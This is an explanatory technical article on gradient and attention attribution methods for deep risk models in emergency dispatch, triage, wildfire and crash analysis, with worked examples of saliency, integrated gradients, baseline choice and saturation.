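# Gradient and attention explanations of deep risk models in public safety services

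## Risk models in public services and what an attribution is

A risk model is a computer program that takes the record of a case, such as an emergency call, a hospital note or a day of weather over a forest, and returns a risk score, usually the probability that something harmful is happening or soon will. An operator, such as a dispatcher, triage nurse or fire manager, then decides whether to act on the score. Many newer models are deep neural networks, which compute the score through a long series of arithmetic steps that nobody can read as reasoning. Researchers have therefore built methods that mark which parts of the input produced a given score. Two common methods use gradient attribution, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each input, and attention weights, which are numbers that some networks already compute as they run.

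Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure covers far more than risk scores. The respondents wanted AI to begin with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

### Four kinds of score, in service and in research

In Copenhagen, a deep model alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests during emergency calls. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest for every second of a call, using everything said so far. Once the probability passes a preset threshold, a warning can appear on the dispatcher's main screen. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*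 (Hildt, 2025) points out that the warning comes without any explanation. The dispatcher therefore cannot see what triggered it. The Copenhagen service took the model into daily practice after a randomised trial, according to *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023). Seattle also runs AI on all its 911 medical calls, but the live prompts there concern diversion to a nurse line, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

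Medical triage notes are short texts that staff write when a patient arrives at an emergency department. A triage model combines such a note with vital signs to assign an urgency level (most scales have five). These models are still at the research stage. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 papers on language models for emergency departments. Five dealt with triage, and none of the 46 reported clinical deployment in an emergency department. According to the survey, most evaluations use notes or records completed later in the visit, which makes the models look more accurate than they would be when the patient arrives.

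Crime forecasting has been in use longer. Police agencies use it to predict where crime will happen or who will be involved. The version relevant here estimates how many crimes each area will have in the next period. In 2011 the US National Institute of Justice backed implementations in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. The deep networks that forecast crime counts, including one built on Chicago records, are research models.

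Wildfire models estimate danger over a region for the next day. In *Trustworthy Data-Driven Wildfire Risk Prediction and Understanding in Western Canada*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one on weather, vegetation, terrain, past fires and human settlement, at a resolution of one kilometre and one day. It is also a research model. They write that the tool fire agencies use most widely is still the Canadian Fire Weather Index, a set of formulas based on weather.

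Many of the scores that public services rely on are of this simpler sort. Another example is the National Early Warning Score, which hospital staff compute by adding up points for vital signs. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* compares it with language models that read triage notes. Formulas, points tables and sets of decision trees have no attention layers, so they have no attention weights. The score from a points table also changes in jumps, so gradients are of little use. They are also hardly needed, because a nurse can read off how many points each vital sign added.

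### From a phone call to a score

Suppose a model scores an emergency call for cardiac arrest using only two phrases. Let x1 equal 1 if the caller says "not breathing" and 0 otherwise, and let x2 equal 1 if the caller says "unresponsive" and 0 otherwise. The phrases correspond to the two questions that the *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness* gives as the standard approach for dispatchers, which are whether the person is conscious and whether the person is breathing normally.

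The two-phrase example is simpler than real calls, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow by hand. For *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025) listened to 375 calls in Western Australia that call-takers had dispatched as cardiac arrest. In 265 of them the caller said, in these or similar words, that the patient was not breathing, and 86.8% of those patients were in arrest. The share across all 375 calls was 85.3%, because call-takers had already picked them out, so the 86.8% figure does not show how well the phrase would predict arrest among ordinary calls. Of 32 callers who said that the patient was breathing, 15 also said at some point that the patient was not.

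A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear rule; training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit past cases. The forward pass is the calculation that runs from the inputs, here x1 and x2, through the layers to one raw number, the logit z, which can take any value. The sigmoid function then squeezes the logit into a probability:

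σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of −3 gives a risk score of about 0.05, a logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a real call, the input for "not breathing", x1, is never 0.9, but the network can still compute an output for that value, so the gradient exists. The backward pass computes the gradient for every input in one sweep, working layer by layer from the output back to the inputs.

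Models that process whole transcripts first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers. An attention layer then updates each position in the text with a weighted average of information from the positions available to it. A position's attention weight is its share of that average, between 0 and 1. Transformers, the design behind current language models, consist largely of attention layers, but a deep model does not need them. Wenstrup and colleagues built their Copenhagen stroke model from plain layered networks and found that a transformer did no better, perhaps because they had too few confirmed strokes to train it on.

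### What an attribution measures

An attribution is a number for each input feature, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to one prediction. One way to make this exact is to choose a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information", and divide the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline among the features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) takes this approach and notes that when the baseline output is close to zero, this amounts to distributing the prediction over the inputs. For example, if the model scores 0.91 for a call with both "not breathing" and "unresponsive" and 0.01 for a call with neither, an attribution might assign 0.60 to "not breathing" and 0.30 to "unresponsive", which accounts for the whole difference of 0.90.

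The values 0.60 and 0.30 depend on how we measure contribution. If "not breathing" is nearly enough by itself to produce a high score, deleting "unresponsive" from the call will hardly lower the score, yet adding "unresponsive" to a call with neither phrase might raise it a great deal. Both changes are reasonable measures of how much the phrase contributed. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the field has no agreed definition of attribution and usually no known right answer to check one against, which has led to many competing methods.

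An attribution, however it is defined, describes the model rather than the patient or the fire. Wenstrup and colleagues used occlusion, which hides a word and measures how the prediction changes, to find the words that mattered most to their stroke model. In calls that the model classed as stroke, the top word was "ambulance", ahead of "blood clot" and "double vision". The calls came from a non-emergency helpline that seldom sends an ambulance, so the word probably signals that the call-taker already suspected something serious and that the model had learned to copy that suspicion. A call-taker who treated the highlighted word as new evidence would be relying on her own earlier suspicion.

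Better models would not remove the difficulty. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and whose explanation correctly reports how the model is organised. The model may share the structure of the phenomenon, or it may reach the same predictions in a different way. Her evidence is the same in both cases, but in the second she would be wrong to read the explanation as an account of the world. In the wildfire work, Xu and colleagues applied SHAP, an attribution method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and they present the result as "mechanistic understanding of wildfire controls". The SHAP values show only that their model relied mostly on temperature-related inputs in the 2023 and 2024 seasons. Fire scientists know on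 other grounds that heat promotes fire.

An attribution also does not justify a decision. The two are easy to confuse because some definitions of explainability include justification. One definition that Hildt collects requires a system to "adequately justify the rationale behind decisions", while another requires only an explanation of how the system generates its outputs. Suppose that a triage model lowers a patient's urgency because the note mentions an interpreter. A perfectly accurate attribution would assign a large negative number to the word "interpreter". The nurse would then know what lowered the score, but the attribution would not justify making the patient wait.

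An attribution does not show whether a model's confidence is justified. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* prints a triage note that its model classed as self-harm with a probability of 0.99, although the label was "not self-harm". The largest SHAP contributions came from words about the patient's psychiatric history and an earlier injury. These were reasonable to consider, but the note also said that there were no new injuries. The attributions showed how the model arrived at 0.99, but not that 0.99 was wrong. Estimating uncertainty takes a further calculation. Xu and colleagues compute the uncertainty of each fire prediction alongside the SHAP values, and find that it is highest where the prediction is ambiguous.

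### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be false even as a description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers often conflate. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

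An experiment on an image classifier shows that an attribution can miss what determined a prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to tell sheep from cows, with a red square added to the bottom right corner of the training images that contained sheep. The network soon relied on the square, and it classified a test photograph of a sheep without one as a cow. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that shades the regions of an image behind a prediction, mainly shaded the sheep. A viewer would conclude that the network had relied on the animal's features and misclassified it, but the error was due to the missing square, which Grad-CAM could not show because it shades only what is in the picture. A dispatch model could fail in the same way if it had learned to depend on a phrase that a caller never used.

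Attributions have similar problems with medical images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital tag onto the images of the youngest group, and the models learned to rely on it. Attributions could pick out the tag when the researchers knew about it and tested images that carried it. On images without the tag, the explanations did not reliably distinguish a tag-dependent model from a sound one. In a companion study with 200 participants and a dog-breed classifier, those who were not warned about the planted flaw could not detect it with any of the explanation methods tested.

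An explanation that looks wrong, on the other hand, may accurately show what the model uses. *Evaluating Explainability*, a January 2026 framework for medical imaging, gives the example of an explanation that highlights patient information printed in the background of a scan. A radiologist would find this absurd, but if the classifier does use that text to separate sick from healthy patients, the explanation is faithful and reveals a defect that a highlight on the tumour would have hidden.

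People cannot judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they should not be asked to, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly either, so they assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

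An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could trust the output when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would never show what the model actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that no method can be perfectly faithful, so they call for ways to judge when an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

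What makes an explanation good enough depends partly on the time available. A dispatcher has seconds while the caller is still on the line. A fire manager placing crews for tomorrow has most of a day, and a police planner reviewing how a forecast has influenced patrols may have months. Each needs an explanation that is accurate enough, quick enough to compute and clear enough to act on in that time.

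## Gradient attributions and how they are computed

All gradient attribution methods use the gradients from the backward pass. The simplest method reports them unchanged, which shows how strongly the score would react to a change in each input. Other methods multiply, average or add up the gradients to measure how much each input contributed to the score. These two measures can rank the inputs differently.

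### The plain gradient

For a model f and a case x, the plain gradient attribution, also known as saliency, gives feature i the value

saliency_i = ∂f/∂x_i, computed at x

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient to draw heat maps for an image classifier. They start from a linear model, in which each pixel has a fixed weight and a larger weight means a more important pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The gradient therefore measures local sensitivity, meaning which inputs would need to change least to move the score most.

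Simonyan and colleagues discarded the sign of the gradient, so their maps show how strongly a pixel affects the score but not in which direction. Operators usually need the sign. A triage nurse who sees that blood pressure mattered will want to know whether it raised or lowered the urgency.

Raw gradients also depend on units. The gradient of a fire danger score with respect to temperature is 1.8 times as large in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, because a Celsius degree is a bigger step, so changing the unit can change where temperature ranks among the inputs. Developers often rescale all inputs to a common spread before training, and each gradient then measures how fast the score changes per typical amount of variation in that input.

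It also matters whether one differentiates the logit z or the risk score p. For a sigmoid output the two gradients are related by

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂x_i

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a risk score of 0.5 and about 0.048 at 0.95. It is the same for every input of one case, so it does not change their ranking. But an input with the same effect on the logit looks more than five times weaker in the case scored 0.95, which makes comparisons between cases misleading. With several classes, such as five triage levels, the probability of one level can rise only because the logits of the others fall. Simonyan and colleagues used logits to avoid this.

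Gradients can also fluctuate sharply between inputs that are almost identical. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved from one photograph to another that no person could tell apart from it, and the gradient for a single pixel changed greatly on the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input n times and average the gradients:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) × Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i, computed at x + ε_k

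Each ε_k is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. For the paper's main image classifier, noise of 10% to 20% of the input range worked well, and using more than 50 draws changed little. The result is still a sensitivity, but averaged over inputs near the case.

The evidence for SmoothGrad in that paper is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found the maps more coherent than those of competing methods, which supports the maps' plausibility but doesn't establish their faithfulness. They concede that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map may accurately show what the network uses. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that SmoothGrad's noise pushes some samples outside the range of valid inputs, which introduces further noise into the map. Records with yes/no fields such as "not breathing" are especially prone to this problem, because almost any noise turns a 1 into an invalid value such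 as 1.1 or 0.9.

### From sensitivity to contribution

In a linear model, a feature adds its weight times its value to the output. Gradient times input applies the same idea to a deep network:

gradient times input_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

A feature with the value 0 therefore always receives an attribution of 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight the ball. In a dispatch record where 0 means that the caller did not say a phrase, the method can never show that the phrase's absence mattered.

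A small example shows how gradient times input differs from a true division of the score. Take the two-phrase model again, with x1 for "not breathing" and x2 for "unresponsive", and suppose that the logit is −3 + f, where

f = 2·x1 + x1·x2

The constant −3 does not affect any gradient, so we can leave it out of f. "Not breathing" adds 2 on its own. "Unresponsive" adds 1 only if the caller also says "not breathing". A call with both phrases has an f of 3 and a risk score of 0.5, compared with a risk score of 0.05 for a call with neither.

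The gradients at (1,1) are

∂f/∂x1 = 2 + x2 = 3
∂f/∂x2 = x1 = 1

Both inputs equal 1, so gradient times input also gives 3 and 1. These add up to 4, but f is 3. The extra 1 comes from the term x1·x2, which the method counts in full for both phrases.

The values 3 and 1 are the amounts by which f falls when each phrase is deleted by itself. Deleting "not breathing" from the call lowers f from 3 to 0, and deleting "unresponsive" lowers it from 3 to 2. Gradient times input gives these effects exactly here because f is linear in each input when the other stays fixed. In a real network it only approximates them, sometimes poorly. When phrases work together, their separate effects do not add up to the value of f.

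Integrated gradients, the method proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, divides the score without counting anything twice. It starts at a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual case x, and averages the gradients along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i, computed at x′ + α(x − x′), dα

With the baseline (0,0), the point at fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input is (α, α). The gradient there is 2 + α for "not breathing" and α for "unresponsive". As α goes from 0 to 1, these gradients average 2.5 and 0.5. Both inputs change by 1, so the attributions are also 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3. The method splits the joint term evenly between the two phrases.

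This agreement between the sum and the output is an example of completeness, the axiom that attributions must add up to f(x) − f(x′). Integrated gradients always satisfies completeness because adding up the changes along a path gives the total change from start to finish.

Developers can also use completeness to check the computation, which replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line. If the attributions add up to a number far from f(x) − f(x′), the developer has used too few points. In the example, the m equally spaced points used in the original formula give a sum of 3 + 1/m, which is 4 for one point (the same as gradient times input), 3.1 for ten and 3.01 for a hundred. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

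### What the axioms require and what they leave open

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses axioms to justify its method because its authors found that experiments could not distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. It sets out five requirements in addition to completeness.

The paper's sensitivity axiom requires a nonzero attribution for a feature if a case and its baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. The plain gradient violates this axiom under saturation, when the output no longer responds to small changes in an input that matters. A companion axiom requires zero attribution for any feature on which the function does not depend. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output for every possible input, even if they compute it differently. Linearity requires that if a service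 combines two models by a weighted sum, their attributions combine with the same weights. Two inputs must also receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in both the case and the baseline.

Other paths from the baseline to the case, besides the straight line, also satisfy completeness. If we raise "not breathing" from 0 to 1 first and then "unresponsive", the attributions are 2 and 1. In the opposite order they are 3 and 0. Both pairs add up to 3. The paper's main argument for the straight line is a proof that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

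However, averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. The Shapley value, which SHAP is based on, does this by averaging over every order in which the features could change. In the two-phrase example, it gives 2.5 and 0.5, the same as integrated gradients, but the two methods can differ. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input at 1, while the Shapley value gives half to each. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that preferring one method to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

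The straight line also has a practical drawback. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found that on image classifiers it passes through regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients, and those pixels then appear in the attribution. Their variant moves the features with the smallest gradients first. In the two-phrase model, it would raise "unresponsive" first, because that phrase's gradient at the baseline is 0, and would assign 0 to "unresponsive" and 3 to the other phrase. A dispatcher seeing this would think that "unresponsive" had played no part. For the same call, integrated gradients would assign it a sixth of the total, even though both explanations are complete.

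A correct sum is therefore not evidence that the attribution is divided correctly among the inputs. The axioms also allow points on the path that resemble nothing in the training data, such as a call in which somebody half said "not breathing". An attribution that satisfies implementation invariance cannot reveal which internal steps a network used to reach its output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a theorem that no method can combine linearity and completeness with a further criterion akin to faithfulness, so some disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

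DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also divide up the output, but by changing the rules of the backward pass. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the baseline and the case and records how much each internal value differs between the two. In the backward pass, it replaces each local slope with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the values that fed the last layer, in proportion to what each added to the sum, then repeats this down to the inputs while keeping the total constant. Each method needs only about one backward pass. Their weakness is that they lack implementation invariance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows this by constructing two networks with identical outputs for which each method gives different attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the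 Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the criticism, while Sarpong and Commey hold that whether the property fails depends on the propagation rule and the type of network. They also note that in some simple networks a common form of relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input, so it can have the same faults.

### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the model's output for a case and its output for a baseline, so the explanation depends on which baseline is chosen. For the call with both phrases, three reasonable baselines give three different explanations. The second row of the table is for a hypothetical service where 80% of reviewed calls contain "not breathing" and 20% contain "unresponsive".

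| Baseline | Question | "Not breathing" | "Unresponsive" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase (0, 0) | Why is the logit higher than for a call with neither phrase? | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Average call (0.8, 0.2) | Why is it higher than for a typical call? | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| Same call, before "unresponsive" (1, 0) | Why did it just rise? | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the baseline is the average call, "unresponsive" receives a larger attribution than "not breathing", because most callers say "not breathing" and the phrase does little to distinguish this call. If the baseline is the same call a moment earlier, "not breathing" receives zero attribution. None of these attributions is wrong. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x1·x2, and they ask every study that reports attributions to state its baseline.

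A zero baseline makes sense for phrases, where 0 means that the caller did not say them, but less sense for measurements. A blood pressure of 0 would compare the patient with someone who has no heartbeat, and a temperature of 0 degrees Celsius would compare the current weather with a cold day. If the developers have rescaled each input so that its mean is 0, a zero baseline represents the average case, even if nobody intended that. Some clinical models also store 0 when nobody took a measurement, so 0 can mean either "average" or "missing".

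*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that conveys no signal and for which the model's output is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. This advice is hard to apply to risk models because every possible record may carry some information, and a record of zeros may be so unlike any real case that the model's output for it is arbitrary.

An average baseline suits an operator who compares cases, such as a fire manager deciding which district most needs a crew. But a feature at its average value receives zero attribution, however much the model relies on it. In a dry August, for example, every district is dry, so drought would receive little attribution against that month's average. The average may also describe an unrealistic case, such as a patient who is 50% male. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative called expected gradients, which draws many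 real cases from the training data, uses each in turn as the baseline, and averages the results.

### Explaining a rise in risk

Many alerts go off because a score has risen. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes a system that sends a red alert when a patient's predicted risk of death is high or has risen enough since the previous day. The accompanying SHAP plots explain each day's probability. A long-standing illness that accounts for most of that probability can dominate the plot on the day of the alert even though it has not changed, so the doctor still has to work out what is new.

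Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, built a baseline for this purpose from the patient's own record. The baseline matches the record up to the moment when the clinician last looked. After that, it has a measurement wherever the real record does, but each one repeats the last value from before that moment. Suppose a patient's temperature is 99°F at noon, 100.1 at one o'clock, 100.2 at two and 100.9 at three, and the clinician last looked at half past one. The baseline is then 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1.

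Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path because the gradient at a single point can miss a feature's effect. For example, if a patient's temperature has risen from 98°F to 102°F, a slight change around 102°F may hardly affect the predicted risk. But the path from 98°F to 102°F crosses the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the model may respond strongly, and the average includes that response.

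Worried clinicians order more tests, so a burst of tests can raise the predicted risk whatever the results are. The frozen record keeps the same pattern of measurements, including the burst, so the attributions leave out the burst's effect. They add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real and frozen records, which may not equal the rise in risk that the clinician saw on the screen.

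Hardt and colleagues tested the method on intensive care records, using a recurrent network, which reads a record step by step, to predict death in hospital. An alert went off when the predicted risk was at least 0.2 and at least 50% higher than it had been twelve hours after admission. For 40 alerts, an intensive care doctor and two medical students judged whether each method's three top-ranked measurements showed that the patient had got worse.

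With the frozen baseline, 57% of the chosen measurements did (95% interval 47% to 68%), compared with 31% for plain gradients, 33% for attention weights and 24% for random choice. But odds ratios, which are simple statistics computed from the patient records without a neural network, reached 52%, well within the margin of error. In a second task, detecting acute kidney injury, the label's definition determined which measurements were relevant. Integrated gradients ranked a relevant measurement first in 55% of 100 cases, compared with 52% for plain gradients and 53% for odds ratios.

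A case of suspected sepsis shows what the frozen baseline adds. The patient's risk had risen from 62.3% to 86.2%. Integrated gradients picked out low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean pressure of 74. Neither pressure would by itself require emergency action, but they had previously been 72 and 95 for hours, and the raters accepted all three findings as evidence of decline. The odds ratios selected measurements that included an oxygen level of 100%, probably because such levels are common among patients on ventilators, but this patient's level had also been 100% before.

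The mortality ratings measure plausibility, meaning whether the explanations looked clinically sensible. Hardt and colleagues generated the alerts with one model and the explanations with others, and they acknowledge that the explanations may therefore not be faithful to the alerts. They leave open whether such explanations would help clinicians make decisions.

### Words and categories

A gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change in an input, but many inputs in public safety records are categories, such as car or motorcycle, that cannot change slightly. Numbering vehicle types 1, 2 and 3 would make a gradient possible, but its value would depend on the arbitrary order of the numbers. Developers usually give each category its own input, set to 1 if the category applies and 0 if it does not. The network can then compute an output for an input of 0.5, but the training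 cases contained only 0s and 1s, so training did little to control how the output behaves between them.

Words raise the same difficulty. But the list of numbers that stands for a token inside a language model, called its embedding, can change slightly even though the token cannot. The usual solution is to compute the gradient for every number in the embedding, multiply each gradient by the number itself, and add up the products:

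attribution of token n = Σ_j e_nj × ∂f/∂e_nj

Here e_nj is the j-th number in the embedding of token n. This is gradient times input again, with the products summed to give each token one value. Integrated gradients works the same way along a path from baseline embeddings.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends embeddings of all zeros as the baseline for text. The paper acknowledges that no word has such an embedding, but argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. It uses this baseline to examine a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. The attributions showed sensible triggers, such as "how many" for a number, but also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A developer can use this finding immediately because the name clearly should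 not affect the answer type.

The method still assigns a number to each token, although meaning often depends on how tokens combine. A tokenizer may split "not breathing" into "not" and "breathing", and "breathing" by itself would be reassuring. Adding the two attributions gives a total for the phrase but does not show that the model processed the words together.

### Gradient attribution on crash narratives

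*CrashSage* (Zhen and Yang, 2025) applied gradient attribution to road safety. Zhen and Yang converted Washington State crash records from 2020 to 2022 into written narratives and trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to distinguish crashes with no or minor injury from those with serious injury or death. The tool is for analysing past crashes to guide road safety measures and is not used to dispatch help.

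The trained model classified 74% of crashes correctly, slightly more than the 73% that the much larger GPT-4o achieved after seeing two examples. However, the dataset was artificially balanced. Only about 3.5% of the original crashes were serious, and Zhen and Yang raised that share to 40% by discarding most of the minor ones. Accuracy across all crashes could be quite different.

To explain a classification, they multiply each token's embedding by its gradient, as in the formula above, to estimate how much the probability of the model's answer would change without that token. They then divide the scores by the largest one and set small and negative scores to zero. As a result, the scores no longer have a meaningful sum, and an analyst cannot see which words counted against the answer.

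The published scores for two crashes are hard to interpret. In a serious crash between a motorcycle and another vehicle, the milepost number, 35.42, had the highest score, 4.52. The road label "MAINLINE" scored 4.37 and the year 3.61, while "motorcycle's" scored only 2.68. "Intoxication" also scored 2.68, although it appears in the narrative only where intoxication is ruled out. In the minor crash, the year again scored higher than the references to dusk or the two-lane road.

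Zhen and Yang interpret the high scores for dates and places as a sign that time and location influence severity. But the model may have memorised details of particular crashes, which would be a defect, or the attributions may be noisy. Deleting the milepost from the narrative and rerunning the model would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but they report no such test. Road safety experts did not check the attributions either.

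The same uncertainty affects their summary across many crashes, which counts how often high-scoring factors occur together and places intoxication and alcohol at the centre. A word can score highly even when it is negated in the narrative, so the frequency of "intoxication" may partly reflect how often the subject is mentioned. An agency planning roadside checks would do better to start from the crash-record field for whether the driver had been drinking than from these counts.

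## Gradient saturation and its remedies

Saturation occurs when small changes in an input that matters no longer change the output. A gradient method then gives that input an attribution near zero, and an operator may conclude that the model ignored it. Saturation can occur in the sigmoid that produces the risk score, in the layers before it, or in the softmax that produces attention weights, and each needs a different remedy.

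### Saturation at the output

As the previous section showed, differentiating the risk score p instead of the logit multiplies every gradient in a case by the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at a score of 0.99. A phrase with the same effect on the logit therefore looks about 25 times weaker in a call scored 0.99 for arrest than in one scored 0.5. The ranking of inputs within each call stays the same, and developers can avoid the problem by differentiating the logit.

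This reasoning assumes a single sigmoid output. With several classes, the choice between logit and probability can change the sign of an attribution. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that a feature can raise the logit of a class and still lower its probability, because it raises the logits of other classes more. For example, chest pain might raise the logit of the second most urgent level but lower its probability, because it raises the logit of the most urgent level more.

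The reasoning also assumes a single gradient. Integrated gradients averages many gradients along a path, and the sigmoid's slope changes along that path. In the two-phrase model of the previous section, with a logit of −3 + 2·x1 + x1·x2, "unresponsive" receives a sixth of the rise in the logit but nearly a fifth of the rise in the risk score, because the logit's gradient with respect to "unresponsive" is largest near the end of the path, where the sigmoid is also steepest.

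### Saturation inside the network

Explaining the logit does not help if the logit itself has stopped responding. Suppose the phrases now enter the logit through

f = min(1, x1 + x2)

Either phrase alone raises f to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Networks can easily compute a cap like this because min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where ReLU, their most common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with 0.

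In a call with both phrases, x1 + x2 is 2, well above the cap. A small change in either input leaves f at 1, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. Deleting just "not breathing" or just "unresponsive" also leaves f at 1, and f falls to 0 only when both are deleted. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares such cases to a firing squad, an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him. If we imagine stopping one soldier at a time, the prisoner still dies, so neither soldier appears responsible.

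Integrated gradients solves this case. On the straight path from (0,0) to (1,1), f rises until the halfway point and then stays at 1. The gradient for each phrase is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, which averages to 0.5. Each phrase therefore gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the whole change in f.

Saturation can occur with a single feature. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) repeats a standard example that amounts to f = min(1, x) with x = 2. The gradient is 0, but resetting x to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0, so deleting the feature reveals its effect. A temperature far above the fever threshold could behave like this. Deletion fails only when features are redundant, which is probably common in emergency calls because frightened callers repeat themselves.

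Sarpong and Commey trace saturation to the shape of the function around the case. Any method that relies only on that local shape will miss the effect, including integrated gradients with a single point. In the two-phrase example, ten equally spaced points give each phrase 0.4 (counting the gradient at the corner as 0), and a hundred give 0.49. A steeper rise needs more points. If f were min(1, 10·x1 + 10·x2), it would reach the cap after 5% of the path, all ten points would fall on the flat part, and both attributions would be 0. A developer who checked completeness would notice the error, because the attributions would add up to 0 while f had changed by 1.

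### Saturation in the attention softmax

When an attention layer updates a position, it scores each position it might draw on by comparing two lists of numbers, a query from the position being updated and a key from the position being scored. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer uses these weights to average the values, which are the lists that carry each position's information.

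The slope of an attention weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), the same formula as for the sigmoid. A weight of 0.99 has a slope of 0.0099, so almost no gradient passes back through the scores. *Echo* (2026) derives the exact gradient of an attention layer's output with respect to the query and shows that concentrated attention suppresses it.

The gradient still flows through the values, so a position with a weight of 0.99 passes on 99% of the gradient that reaches the average. Suppose a layer gives "blue" a weight of 0.99 while updating the word "lips". "Blue" can keep its attribution through its value, but "lips" receives almost no attribution for supplying the query that made the layer attend to "blue".

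The slope is also tiny near 0, where most attention weights lie. *LASER* (2024) reports that in a language model with 2.2 billion parameters, about 80% of attention weights were below 10⁻³ during training and about 20% were below 10⁻⁷.

Gradients can vanish even at moderate weights. Edin and colleagues show that the gradient of the logit z with respect to the attention score s_j is

∂z/∂s_j = a_j × Σ_k a_k (g_j − g_k)

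Here g_k is the rate at which the logit changes with the weight a_k. Raising one score increases its own weight and reduces the others, so only differences in g_k between positions matter. In their example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. If the logit is the weighted average of the values, it equals 1. The slope of the first weight with respect to its own score is 0.25, the highest possible, but the logit's gradient with respect to that score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Removing that score shifts its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the logit stays at 1.

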